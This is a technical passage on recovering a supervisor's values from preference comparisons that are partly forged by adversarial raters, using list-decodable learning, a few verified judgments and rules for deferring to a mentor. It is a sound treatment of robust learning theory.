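The theorem about lists also needs strongly convex losses, which comparisons don't provide. The loss from a single comparison varies only along the direction of $x$ and is flat along the other $d-1$ directions. The usual remedy, adding a penalty $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}\|w\|^2$, supplies the missing curvature but doesn't make the theorem useful, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. With Gaussian features of unit variance, the penalty shrinks the best-fitting $w$ to a length of at most $0.4/\kappa$,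 while the theorem's error bound for $\alpha = 0.1$ is at least $2.7/\kappa$ before constant factors. A list containing only the zero vector would therefore have a smaller error than the theorem guarantees, whatever $\kappa$ the designer picks.

Even if one method gives only a weak bound, another might succeed. To find out, it helps to start with an easier problem in which each rater reports a number instead of a choice.

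### Anti-concentration

In list-decodable linear regression, a genuine rater who sees the feature difference $x$ reports the exact score gap $y = w^*\cdot x$, where $w^*$ is the vector of the supervisor's weights. The other raters may report anything. In *List-Decodable Linear Regression*, Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari (2019) worked out what conditions the features must meet for a short list to exist.

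One method is to list every linear rule that exactly fits the reports of some group of $\alpha n$ raters. The list must contain $w^*$, because the genuine raters form such a group. But the adversary can arrange the other reports so that the number of rules grows exponentially with $d$.

Suppose instead that the learner can divide the whole pool into separate groups of at least $\alpha n$ raters, with one rule fitting each group exactly. There are at most $1/\alpha$ groups, so at least one contains a share $\alpha$ or more of the genuine raters. Call that group's rule $w_j$. Both $w_j$ and $w^*$ fit those genuine raters, so $(w_j - w^*)\cdot x = 0$ for at least a share $\alpha$ of the genuine comparisons. If $v\cdot x$ is rarely zero for any fixed nonzero $v$, this can happen only when $w_j = w^*$.

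The condition on the features is anti-concentration. Features are $\delta$-anti-concentrated if

$$P[v\cdot x = 0] < \delta \quad \text{for every } v \neq 0$$

For value models, any two different sets of weights must give the same score gap on less than a fraction $\delta$ of comparisons. The argument above requires $\delta = \alpha$. Features with a bell-shaped distribution satisfy this for any $\alpha$, because the difference between the two score gaps is then continuous and equals zero with probability zero.

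The raters may not divide into such groups, so the full proof uses a random choice among overlapping groups. The learner considers all groups of $\alpha n$ raters that fit a single rule, and draws from them so that every rater is used as evenly as possible. Karmalkar and colleagues show that such a draw contains, on average, at least a share $\alpha$ of the genuine raters. If the learner draws $20/(\alpha-\delta)$ groups and lists their rules, the list includes $w^*$ with 99% probability. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and bell-shaped features, the list has about 200 entries.

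They also proved that anti-concentration is necessary in the following sense. For every whole number $q \ge 2$, there are features for which $P[v\cdot x = 0]$ never exceeds $1/q$, but no algorithm can guarantee a list shorter than $d$ when $\alpha = 1/q$. These features fail the condition only because the probability equals $1/q$ for some $v$, when it must be below $1/q$.

### A supervisor who cares about one feature

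For $q = 2$, suppose each feature is $+1$ when the first answer has more of it and $-1$ when the second does, and all combinations of feature values are equally common. Each rater judges one pair. Half the raters are genuine and care only about feature $i$, so they answer $y = x_i$. The forgers always answer the reverse, $y = -x_i$.

The table shows the expected votes for the first answer from 400 such raters when accuracy and brevity are the only features. Each kind of pair goes to 100 raters, and 50 of them are genuine.

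| First answer, compared with the second | If genuine raters want accuracy | If genuine raters want brevity |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate and briefer | 50 genuine + 0 forged | 50 genuine + 0 forged |
| More accurate but longer | 50 genuine + 0 forged | 0 genuine + 50 forged |
| Less accurate but briefer | 0 genuine + 50 forged | 50 genuine + 0 forged |
| Less accurate and longer | 0 genuine + 50 forged | 0 genuine + 50 forged |

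The learner sees only the totals, and every total is 50 out of 100. With $d$ features, the answers also look like fair coin tosses unrelated to the features, whatever $i$ is, so adding more raters would not help the learner identify $i$.

Each possible weight vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Any two are $\sqrt2$ apart, so no list entry can be within 0.7 of both. With $d$ features, a list of $m$ entries therefore has at most an $m/d$ chance, in the worst case, of including one within 0.7 of the supervisor's vector. Guaranteeing such an entry takes at least $d$ entries, or $2d$ if the supervisor might want less of a feature instead of more. With 4,096 features, a list of 20 has at most a 0.5% chance of success in the worst case.

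The table also shows how the grouping argument fails. Suppose the genuine raters want accuracy. For 100 of the 200 genuine raters, the more accurate answer was also the briefer one, so they chose the briefer answer. Another 100 raters, all forgers, also chose the briefer answer, which in their case was the less accurate one. These 200 raters fit the brevity rule perfectly and are as numerous as the genuine group, although none of them cares about brevity. The accuracy and brevity rules agree on exactly half of all pairs, but anti-concentration with $\alpha = 1/2$ requires them to agree on fewer than half.

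Karmalkar and colleagues point out that the construction doesn't need an adversary. If the second half of the raters were principals who sincerely disliked feature $i$, the data would be the same, and the learner could recover neither group's values.

### Which features are safe

Knowledge about the supervisor can sometimes make a short list possible even when the condition fails. Karmalkar and colleagues recover a short list with two-valued features when all the weights in $w^*$ have the same size and differ only in sign. Two such rules that are far apart differ in the signs of many weights, and a sum of many $\pm1$ terms is seldom exactly zero. The sum is zero half the time with two terms, but only 8% of the time with a hundred. The case remains difficult when the supervisor cares about just one feature out of thousands.

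Coarse checklists are a risk for the same reason. If the two answers tie on warmth in 40% of comparisons, then two value models that differ only in their weight on warmth give equal score gaps in those comparisons, and the condition fails for any $\alpha$ up to 0.4. The features a language model computes are continuous, which should help. The designer can also avoid showing pairs that tie on most features.

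Bakshi, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians*, note that checking whether a given set of points meets the anti-concentration condition is NP-hard in the worst case. For random points from suitable distributions, they give an algorithm that certifies it in $n^{O(\log d)}$ time when the other parameters are fixed. They use the certificate to extend list-decodable regression beyond bell-shaped features, for example to points spread evenly through a solid cube. If the points lie only at the cube's corners, the features are two-valued, as in the example, and no certificate is possible for $\alpha$ of 1/2 or less. Raghavendra and Yau (2020), in *List Decodable Subspace Recovery*, found that corner points also prevent a learner from solving the related task of finding a low-dimensional subspace that contains the genuine data.

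### The price of a list that exists

Even with bell-shaped features and numerical scores, finding the list may take an impractical amount of data and time. The algorithm of Karmalkar and colleagues is efficient in the sense that, for any fixed $\alpha$, the data and time it needs grow polynomially in $d$. But it needs about $(d/\alpha)^{1/\alpha^4}$ raters, up to a constant in the exponent. At $\alpha = 0.1$, $1/\alpha^4$ is 10,000, so nobody could recruit enough raters.

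Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for List-Decodable Linear Regression*, asked how much of this burden is avoidable. If computing time is ignored, only about $d/\alpha^3$ raters are needed for a list of order $1/\alpha$, or roughly 4 million raters for $d = 4{,}096$ features and $\alpha = 0.1$. If the noise in genuine scores has standard deviation $\sigma$, the error is about $\sigma/\alpha$, up to a logarithmic factor, and no algorithm whose list length is polynomial in $1/\alpha$ can do much better.

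Their main theorem again concerns statistical query algorithms. Each query asks for the average of some bounded function over the population, and the answer is correct to within a stated tolerance. Suppose the true weight vector has length at most 1, the noise is at most $\alpha$, and the algorithm must get within 1/4 of the truth. Then it must do at least one of three things:

- make a number of queries that grows exponentially with a power of $d$
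- return a list that is exponentially long in the same sense
- ask a query so precise that estimating the answer from data would take about $\sigma d^{c/\sqrt\alpha}$ raters, for some constant $c$

If $c$ were 1, the power of $d$ in the last option would be about 270 billion for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $10^{36}$ for $\alpha = 0.01$. The corresponding figures for $d/\alpha^3$ are 4 million and 4 billion.

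In the proof, an adversary hides the genuine raters among outliers. Among raters who report a particular score, the genuine ones have features clustered in a narrow band along the direction of $w^*$. The adversary adds outliers with the same reported score so that the combined features have the same average, variance and higher moments along $w^*$ as a normal distribution. The number of matching moments grows as a power of $1/\alpha$. Only a very high moment, which takes an enormous sample to estimate, distinguishes the direction of $w^*$ from any other.

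The result holds for this class of algorithms, which includes most standard methods in statistics, and its proof needs no unproven assumption about which problems are hard for computers. It does not rule out a fast algorithm of another kind.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also compare this with the case where the raters split into $k$ equal blocs, each following its own well-separated rule. For bell-shaped features, a known algorithm solves that problem with complexity that grows only slightly faster than a polynomial in $k$. Several principals who answer sincerely are therefore much easier to separate than a genuine group hidden by an adversary, at least when the features are well behaved and the raters give scores.

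### Anonymous choices are worse than anonymous scores

The regression results don't carry over to comparisons. When genuine scores have noise of size $\zeta$, the error bound of Karmalkar and colleagues includes a term $\zeta/\alpha$, so the bound is useful only if $\zeta$ is much smaller than $\alpha$. Treating a bare choice as a score adds noise of about 0.6 or more with bell-shaped features. For $\alpha = 0.1$, the error bound would therefore be at least 6, even though the weight vector has length at most 1.

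The trouble goes deeper than a loose bound, as a direct application of the Bradley–Terry formula shows. Suppose the genuine raters choose according to $w^*$ and an equal number of forgers choose according to $-w^*$. If the raters reported scores, the forgers could reverse only the sign. The size of each score would still equal $|w^*\cdot x|$, and the learner could use it to find $w^*$ up to its sign. If they only choose, then for a pair with score gap $\Delta$ the probability that a random rater picks the first answer is

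$$\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}} + \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} = \frac12$$

When $\alpha$ is at most 1/2, the adversary can make every pair split evenly by having $\alpha n$ raters reverse the genuine choices and the rest of its raters toss coins. This works for every possible $w^*$ and any features, so anti-concentration offers no protection. The list then has to cover every direction $w^*$ might point in, and its length grows exponentially with $d$. With 20 features and an error tolerance of half the length of $w^*$, the list needs over a million entries.

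This agrees with what Saravanan, Salla and Kota proved about individual pairs of answers in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). Anonymous forced choices reveal only the average preference for each pair. An even split could come from people who all waver, from two firm and opposed camps, or from people who have no preference but must choose. These cases call for different responses, but no test on anonymous choices can distinguish them. When principals disagree, it may not be possible to learn even a compromise between them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a study of language-model training, proves that anonymous preferences are not enough to learn the users' average reward.

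### Keeping each rater's judgments together

Saravanan and colleagues show that the ambiguity shrinks when the same person judges the same pair twice. They compare how often two different raters disagree with how often one rater contradicts their own earlier answer. Twice the difference between these rates measures firm disagreement between people. In the example with accuracy and brevity, two randomly chosen raters disagree half the time, but no rater ever contradicts themselves. The difference is one half, the largest possible, which shows that the even splits come from two opposed camps rather than from indecision.

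Repeating one question doesn't reveal what the camps want, so raters need to answer many different questions. A batch is all the judgments known to come from one rater. From here on, $n$ is the number of judgments in a batch and $N$ is the number of raters. At least $\alpha N$ of the batches are entirely genuine, and the others may contain anything.

Das, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, gave the first algorithm for regression in this setting. It runs in polynomial time, with no exponent that grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. It needs batches of about $1/\alpha$ judgments, up to logarithmic factors, and returns at most $4/\alpha^2$ candidates, one of which has an error of about

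$$\frac{\sigma\log(2/\alpha)}{\sqrt{n\alpha}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, the list may have up to 400 entries. With 100 judgments per rater, the error is about $0.95\sigma$, ignoring constant factors. Without batches, the 2021 paper's lower bound on the error is about $6.6\sigma$, again ignoring constant factors, even with unlimited data and computing time.

The algorithm starts from a candidate $w$ and computes the direction in which each rater's batch would push it. Genuine raters' pushes point towards $w^*$ on average, with scatter proportional to $\|w-w^*\|/\sqrt n$. The algorithm looks for a cluster of raters whose pushes scatter no more than this, and moves $w$ until the cluster's average push is zero. If genuine raters make up only a share $\alpha$ of the cluster, their average push can still be off by about $\|w-w^*\|/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. This error is smaller than the remaining distance to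 $w^*$ only if $n$ exceeds $1/\alpha$, which sets the minimum batch size.

When $\alpha$ is small, many raters would not answer that many questions. In *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments*, Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) reduced the minimum number of questions per rater to about $\alpha^{-\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta > 0$ and shortened the list to order $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the older method needs about 100 answers per rater, while the new one needs about 10 with $\delta = 1/2$. The error is of order $\sigma\alpha^{-\delta/2}/\sqrt n$. In exchange, the features must satisfy stronger conditions, and the number of raters is a polynomial in $d$ whose degree grows as $\delta$ shrinks. The paper also gives evidence, derived from the statistical query bound, that batches much smaller than $\log(1/\alpha)$ would bring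 back the impractical requirements.

This algorithm multiplies each feature vector by the score the rater gave and averages the products over the batch. With suitably scaled features, a genuine rater's average is an unbiased estimate of $w^*$, so the algorithm can apply a list-decoder for means to these averages. For each candidate on the list, it then subtracts the predicted scores from the reported ones and repeats the procedure on the residuals. The best candidate's error halves in each round.

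Without pruning, a list of 10 candidates would grow to 100 after the second round and 1,000 after the third, so the algorithm prunes the list each round. It keeps a candidate only if there is a group of nearly $\alpha N$ raters whose scores it generally predicts better than any distant candidate does. Two distant candidates can't each predict the same rater's scores better than the other, so their groups barely overlap and only about $1/\alpha$ candidates remain.

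Das and colleagues suggest also using batches once the list exists, by holding back a few of a rater's judgments and checking which candidate predicts them best. A system that serves several principals could use this check to match each person with a value model. The check doesn't show which raters are genuine, because a forger's held-back answers will fit the forged candidate just as well.

### From comparisons to a mean

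Both batch theorems assume numerical scores with noise that is independent of the features. Comparisons violate this assumption because raters are nearly certain about pairs with a large score gap and unsure about close ones. The averaging step still works. The derivation below takes that step from the 2025 paper and the final bound from Charikar and colleagues, but applying the step to comparisons is new.

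Suppose the feature differences $x$ are bell-shaped, with variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. Each rater judges $n$ pairs, and the genuine ones follow the Bradley–Terry formula with weights $w^*$. For each rater, the learner computes

$$Z = \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j x_j$$

Each $y_j x_j$ is the features of the answer the rater chose minus those of the answer the rater rejected, so $Z$ is the average of these differences.

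**The mean.** Let $u$ be the direction of $w^*$ and $s$ its length. The part of $x$ at right angles to $u$ has no influence on the choice, so it averages out to zero. What is left is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z] = c\,u, \qquad c = \mathbb{E}\left[g\tanh\left(\tfrac{s g}{2}\right)\right]$$

where $g$ is a standard bell-shaped variable. The factor $c$ is near zero for raters who choose almost at random and approaches $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$ for raters who never slip. For $s = 2$ it is about 0.61.

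Because $y_j^2 = 1$, multiplying $x_j$ by $y_j$ doesn't change the average of $x_jx_j^\top$. The variance of $y_jx_j$ is therefore at most 1 in every direction, and the variance of $Z$ is at most $1/n$.

**The list.** Each genuine rater is now a point scattered around $c\,u$ with standard deviation at most $1/\sqrt n$, and the other points may be anywhere. This is the mean-estimation problem with $\sigma = 1/\sqrt n$. Given at least $d/\alpha$ raters, the algorithm returns a list of order $1/\alpha$ with at least one entry $\hat\mu_k$ such that

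$$\|\hat\mu_k - c\,u\| \le C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha n}}$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, the square root is $\sqrt{30/n}$. The table assumes that the constant $C$ is 1. An error of this size limits the angle between the list entry and the supervisor's true direction. With bell-shaped features, the share of pairs the entry misorders equals that angle divided by 180°.

| Judgments per rater | Error bound | Pairs in the wrong order, raters never slip | Pairs in the wrong order, $s = 2$ |
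|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.55 | at most 24% | at most 36% |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | at most 7% | at most 9% |

A candidate fitted with a hundred judgments per rater is better than guessing but still poor, and one fitted with a thousand is fairly good. Both counts are well below the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, so no rater supplies enough data to fit a value model alone, and the method pools raters who agree. It would still need about 41,000 raters for that many features. The counts of a hundred and a thousand assume that the constant $C$ is 1. The number of judgments required grows with the square of $C$, so if $C$ were 3, each rater would have to answer nine times as many questions for the same guarantee.

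Repeated rounds help little with comparisons, unlike with scores, because subtracting a candidate's predictions removes only the part of the answers that a linear rule explains. When the features are normally distributed, at least 36% of the variance in a yes-or-no answer remains, however good the candidate is.

The calculation of the mean depends on the features having a bell-shaped distribution. If they don't, the average may point away from $w^*$ even when raters are perfectly consistent. The designer also has to rescale the features first if they are correlated or some vary more than others. The method recovers only the direction of the weights, not their length, but the direction is enough to rank answers. An adversary who can open many accounts can lower $\alpha$.

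Averaging works exactly for the two-valued features of the earlier example, even though they are not bell-shaped. A genuine rater who cares only about feature $i$ has an average of exactly 1 on that feature and close to 0 on all the others, while a forger has an average of $-1$ on feature $i$. The raters therefore form two clumps, and the list shrinks from at least $d$ entries to two. Small batches are enough. With 4,096 features, the chance that some other one-feature rule fits all of a rater's answers is under 1% after 20 questions. The two remaining candidates are opposites, one favoring as much of feature $i$ as possible and the other as little, and each matches half of the raters.

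## How a few verified judgments settle the list

In the one-feature example, the two remaining candidates rank answers in opposite orders. One judgment known to come from the genuine supervisor is enough to choose between them, because the candidate that ranks the supervisor's chosen answer lower can be ruled out.

Charikar and colleagues call learning with such help semi-verified learning. The learner receives the untrusted pool and $k$ verified judgments, which are certain to come from the same source as the genuine data. The name echoes semi-supervised learning, in which an algorithm combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. Once the learner has a short list, it needs the verified judgments only to pick an entry. Estimating 4,096 weights without the untrusted data would take thousands of verified judgments.

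### Trading a list for verified judgments, and back

A learner with a list of $m$ candidates needs about $\log m$ verified judgments to find a good one. Each random judgment has some chance of contradicting a given wrong candidate, so the chance that the candidate stays on the list shrinks exponentially with the number of judgments. A few more judgments are therefore enough for a much longer list.

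Charikar and colleagues also describe the reverse conversion, which turns a method that finds the right answer from the pool plus $k$ verified judgments into one that needs no verified judgments. The learner repeatedly draws $k$ judgments at random from the pool, runs the method as if they were verified, and adds the result to a list. All $k$ are genuine with probability $\alpha^k$, so about $(1/\alpha)^k$ attempts produce a list that probably contains a good answer. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, an attempt has a 1% chance of using only genuine judgments, and 458 attempts include at least one that does with 99% probability. For $k = 12$, the list would need about a trillion entries.

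This conversion also shows when verified judgments must supply most of the information. In the one-feature example with 4,096 features and anonymous raters, half of them forgers, no list shorter than 4,096 entries could guarantee success. If $k$ verified judgments were enough, guessing their outcomes would give a list of about $2^k$ entries, so $k$ must be about 12 or more. A designer who can choose the questions needs only 12, and the untrusted judgments contribute nothing. Each question compares two answers such that half the remaining features favor the first, and the supervisor's choice rules out the half that disagrees with it.

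Crowdsourcing is an easier case because many workers can label the same item. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017), *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2021) and *A Data Prism* (2017) all describe schemes in which the number of verified answers does not grow with the number of items.

### Counting the questions

Suppose the list has $m = 20$ candidates and the designer accepts a failure probability of $\delta = 0.01$. Suppose also that one candidate is exactly right, the verified answers contain no errors, and every other candidate misorders at least a share $\gamma = 10\%$ of randomly chosen pairs. If the features follow a bell curve, a candidate misorders 10% of pairs when its weights point 18° away from the supervisor's.

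A wrong candidate gets through one random question with probability at most 0.9, and through $k$ of them with probability at most $0.9^k$, which is less than $e^{-\gamma k}$. The chance that any wrong candidate survives is therefore below $m e^{-\gamma k}$. This is at most $\delta$ when

$$k \ge \frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{\gamma} = \frac{\ln 2000}{0.1} \approx 76.01$$

so 77 questions are enough. The length of the list hardly matters. With 400 candidates, the most that the first batch algorithm can return for $\alpha = 0.1$, the count rises only to 106. The error rate of the wrong candidates matters far more. If they misorder only 1% of pairs, 20 candidates need 761 questions, although a candidate that good may not be worth eliminating.

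Most random questions are wasted because the candidates agree on them. The learner can compute every candidate's scores for any pair of answers without the supervisor, so it can search for pairs on which the candidates disagree and ask the supervisor only about those. Each reply then eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner needs at most $m - 1 = 19$ questions. If every question splits the remaining candidates as evenly as possible, their number falls from 20 to 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1, which takes five questions.

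There may be no question that splits the candidates evenly. If each candidate differs from the others only on its own special topic, every question separates just one candidate from the rest, and finding the right one among 20 can take 19 questions. The three blocs from the medical example need at most two. If the supervisor prefers a cautious answer to a frank one, only Bloc 2 remains. Otherwise Blocs 1 and 3 remain, and a second question can separate them because they disagree on whether a brief answer is better than a frank one.

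### Verified answers with slips in them

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, so an authentic judgment can favor the answer with the lower score. One contradiction therefore can't rule out a candidate, and the learner has to compare how often each candidate correctly predicts the verified judgments.

Suppose 20% of verified answers are wrong. The learner takes two candidates, asks only about pairs on which they disagree, and gives a point to whichever one matches each answer. If one of the two is exactly right, it wins each point with probability 0.8. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, limits the chance that it fails to win a majority of $k$ points to $e^{-2k(0.3)^2}$. The right candidate must beat 19 others, so the learner aims for a failure probability of $\delta/m$, or 1 in 2,000, in each contest,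 which takes 43 questions per contest.

The number depends heavily on which pairs the supervisor sees. The table gives the count per contest for pairs with different score gaps under the supervisor's true values.

| Score gap | Verified answers that are wrong | Questions per contest |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 10% | 24 |
| 1.4 | 20% | 43 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 96 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 381 |

The true gap is unknown, but the learner can compute the gap each candidate predicts. It should therefore choose pairs on which the candidates disagree strongly over pairs on which both predict a near tie.

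If each of the 19 contests needs its own questions, the total is 817. But one question can often count toward several contests. With random pairs, a 20% slip rate, and wrong candidates that misorder 10% of pairs, about 380 questions are enough to decide all the contests at once.

*The Adaptive k-Meteorologists Problem and Its Application to Structure Learning* (Diuk, Li and Leffler, 2009) studies the same problem with weather forecasters. Each forecaster announces a probability of rain every morning, and the learner sees only whether it rained. A Bradley–Terry value model is such a forecaster, since it gives the probability that the supervisor will pick the first answer. The algorithm makes a prediction when all the remaining forecasts lie within $\varepsilon$ of one another. Otherwise it requests the outcome and adds up the squared errors of the forecasters who disagree. It removes a forecaster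 only when the evidence that another is better is statistically significant.

The number of questions is of order $(m/\varepsilon^2)\ln(m/\delta)$, and Diuk and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This number grows slightly faster than $m$, whereas the number of random questions needed grew only with $\log m$. The growth is faster because they let an adversary choose the questions, and the adversary can arrange for the learner to eliminate the wrong forecasters one at a time. A designer who controls which questions the supervisor sees can avoid this.

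### Scoring a candidate that is only nearly right

List-decodable learning guarantees only that some candidate is nearly correct, so even the best one will contradict some verified judgments. Suppose it misorders 2% of random pairs, every other candidate misorders at least 10%, and all the verified answers are correct. If the learner eliminated candidates at their first error, the best one would survive 77 random questions with probability $0.98^{77}$, or about 21%, so this rule would usually discard it. Asking only about pairs on which the candidates disagree can make this worse, because those pairs include many of the best candidate's errors.

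The learner should instead count errors and keep the candidate with the fewest. With these error rates, about 245 random questions are enough to give the best candidate a 99% chance of making fewer errors than each of the other 19. If the runner-up misorders 3% of pairs instead of 10%, telling the two apart takes many more questions, but picking the wrong one does little harm.

Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, tested a version of this idea on reward models. They trained one network with 100 output heads, each a value model, on the same pooled preferences. Random differences built into the heads keep them from all becoming the same function. For a new user or task, the system takes a few labelled pairs and gives head $j$ the weight

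$$w_j \propto e^{-(\text{number of pairs head } j \text{ gets wrong})}$$

Each error cuts a head's weight by about 63% relative to the others but never removes the head. The final score is the weighted average of all the heads' scores.

On DoNotAnswer, one of the test sets, ten labelled pairs raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3%. Weighting heads by logistic loss instead of by the number of errors raised it to only 62.3%. Logistic loss has no upper limit, so a single mislabelled pair can reduce the weight of a head that was confident of the right answer to almost nothing. When the weighting was so sharp that one head had nearly all the weight, later examples had little effect.

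Gains were smaller across the full set of RewardBench tests. A reward model with 2 billion parameters scored 88.4% on its own, 88.5% after reweighting with five pairs from each test set, and 89.7% with ten. Weights chosen using the test answers reached 93.1%, so a much better combination of heads existed than the one found with ten pairs. No theorem guarantees that the heads include something close to a given supervisor's values, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting cannot recover a target outside the range of the heads.

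### Act on agreement, otherwise defer

A system may not need to identify the right candidate before it starts work. If all the surviving candidates recommend the same action, it makes no difference which one is right. If they disagree, the system can defer by asking for a verified judgment before acting.

This rule applies an algorithm from *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008). In its framework, a learner must either answer accurately or reply "I don't know". It sees the correct answer only when it replies "I don't know", and it may do so only a limited number of times. One example is a bar where a fight breaks out whenever a certain troublemaker is present, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. With 20 regulars there are over a million possible groups, but only $20 \times 19 = 380$ ways to assign the two roles. A learner that answers only when all the remaining assignments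 agree will reply "I don't know" at most 379 times.

The proof carries over directly to value models if one of the $m$ candidates is exactly right and the verified judgments contain no mistakes. The supervisor names the best available action at each deferral, and the system eliminates every candidate that recommended a different one.

The right candidate never contradicts a verified judgment, so it always stays on the list. Whenever all the remaining candidates recommend the same action, the right candidate recommends it too, so the action isn't wrong.

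**The system defers at most $m-1$ times.** It defers only when at least two remaining candidates recommend different actions. The supervisor can name at most one of those actions, so each deferral eliminates at least one candidate. The right candidate always remains, so at most $m-1$ others can be eliminated.

The argument does not depend on the order of the questions or on who chooses them. An adversary who fills 19 of the 20 places on the list can therefore force at most 19 deferrals and cannot cause any wrong actions. To force deferrals, the adversary could, for example, make each planted candidate match the genuine supervisor on all but one kind of decision. A planted candidate that differs only in rare emergencies may stay on the list for years, but its only effect is to make the system ask when the first emergency comes.

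That could still be harmful if the emergency leaves no time to ask. The bound also applies only to one fixed list. If the designer builds a new list from fresh ratings every month, the adversary can force up to 19 more deferrals each month. Keeping the old verified judgments and checking each new list against them reduces that number, because the adversary can't plant a candidate that a stored judgment already contradicts.

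A system that refuses to guess may have to ask many more questions than the number of mistakes it avoids. With 20 candidates, the cautious system may have to ask 19 times. A system that followed the majority of surviving candidates and learned of each mistake afterwards would make at most four mistakes, since each mistake would eliminate at least half of the remaining candidates. The difference can be much greater for larger sets of hypotheses. Li and colleagues give an example with $n$ yes-or-no variables in which a guessing learner makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, while a learner that must never be wrong may have to decline to answer about $2^{n/2}$ times. For $n = 40$, that is 41 mistakes compared with about a million refusals.

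### What breaks when no candidate is exact

Both halves of the proof assume that one candidate is exactly right. If the best candidate is only nearly right, the system may eliminate it the first time it errs. If that happens when two candidates remain, only the impostor's model is left. The system then has no other candidate to compare it with, so it follows that model and never requests another verified judgment.

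Scoring the candidates avoids this but gives up the bound, because a deferral no longer has to eliminate a candidate. Scoring is also vulnerable to an adversary who chooses the questions, since a candidate that misorders 2% of random pairs can misorder every pair the adversary picks. All the candidates may also share an error, in which case they agree and the system acts without ever detecting the mistake.

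A stronger assumption recovers the bound. The following adaptation to value models is not in the paper by Li and colleagues. Suppose the best candidate's score gap between any two actions is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. When choosing between actions $A$ and $B$, the system defers to the supervisor only if one remaining candidate scores $A$ more than $\varepsilon$ above $B$ and another scores $B$ more than $\varepsilon$ above $A$. After the supervisor replies, the system eliminates every candidate that scored the rejected action more than $\varepsilon$ above the other.

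The best candidate is never eliminated, because an error of at most $\varepsilon$ can't put the worse action ahead by more than $\varepsilon$. Each deferral eliminates at least one other candidate, so there are again at most $m-1$ deferrals. If the system does not defer, it takes an action that no remaining candidate scores more than $\varepsilon$ below its rival. The best candidate is among those remaining and its error is at most $\varepsilon$, so the action is worse than its rival by at most $2\varepsilon$.

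List-decodable learning guarantees only a limit on the distance between the candidate's weights and the true ones, which is weaker than this assumption. With 4,096 bell-shaped features, a distance of $\varepsilon$ typically changes a score gap by about $\varepsilon$, but the change can be about $64\varepsilon$ for a pair chosen to exploit the error. To keep the guarantee against an adversary, the system would have to set its tolerance to about $64\varepsilon$, and it would then rarely ask and could often act badly.

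Li and colleagues left open the case where no hypothesis is exactly right. Szita and Szepesvári (2011), in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning*, extended the framework to this case and found that learning can become substantially slower, even in simple problems. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) relaxes the goal. It treats the original framework as the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and declining to answer carries a finite one. If both penalties are finite, the learner can aim for a low total penalty relative to the best available hypothesis, and no hypothesis has to be perfect.

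### Asking a mentor without a short list

Research on safe exploration has produced similar rules for agents that start without a list. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, consider an agent that holds a possibly infinite collection of world-models, each with a degree of belief. The agent keeps the most probable models until they cover a share $\beta$ of its total belief, then picks the plan whose worst result among them is best. It hands control to a mentor when every plan has a worst case of zero reward, or with some probability when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better.

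Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if the designer doesn't know how to describe that event. For any such event, the collection includes a model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can count against this model, so a large enough $\beta$ keeps it in consideration and the agent avoids the event.

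The probability that the agent breaks the precedent is at most $1-\beta$ divided by the agent's initial belief in the catastrophic model. If that belief is one in a thousand, the agent needs $\beta = 0.99999$ to guarantee a probability of at most 1%. The proof assumes that the collection contains the true world-model, and the performance results hold only in the limit. The calculations are also intractable except for very simple collections.

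The agree-or-defer rule puts a much tighter limit on the number of questions, but only because it starts with a finite list. It is also stricter, since it defers whenever a single candidate disagrees. Cohen and Hutter's agent will still act on a plan that scores poorly under some of its models if every alternative has a worse worst case.

The agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell's *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) relies on similarity between situations instead of beliefs over world-models. If the mentor found an action safe in one situation, the same action should be nearly as safe in a similar one. The agent tries to maximize the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all $T$ rounds, and it learns only from what the mentor does when asked.

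Plaut and colleagues prove that similarity alone is not enough. In the worst case, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. Their proof divides a line of situations into many short stretches, each with its own safe action. A question about one stretch reveals nothing about the next, so an agent that asks too rarely has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but over enough rounds these risks add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

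If the mentor's behavior belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn, both the added risk of catastrophe and the rate at which the agent asks for help can go to zero. The agent keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and reduces the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn using these weights, but asks for help if the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the harm each mistake can do. The agree-or-defer rule has no distance check, so it would act on a unanimous list even in a completely unfamiliar situation.

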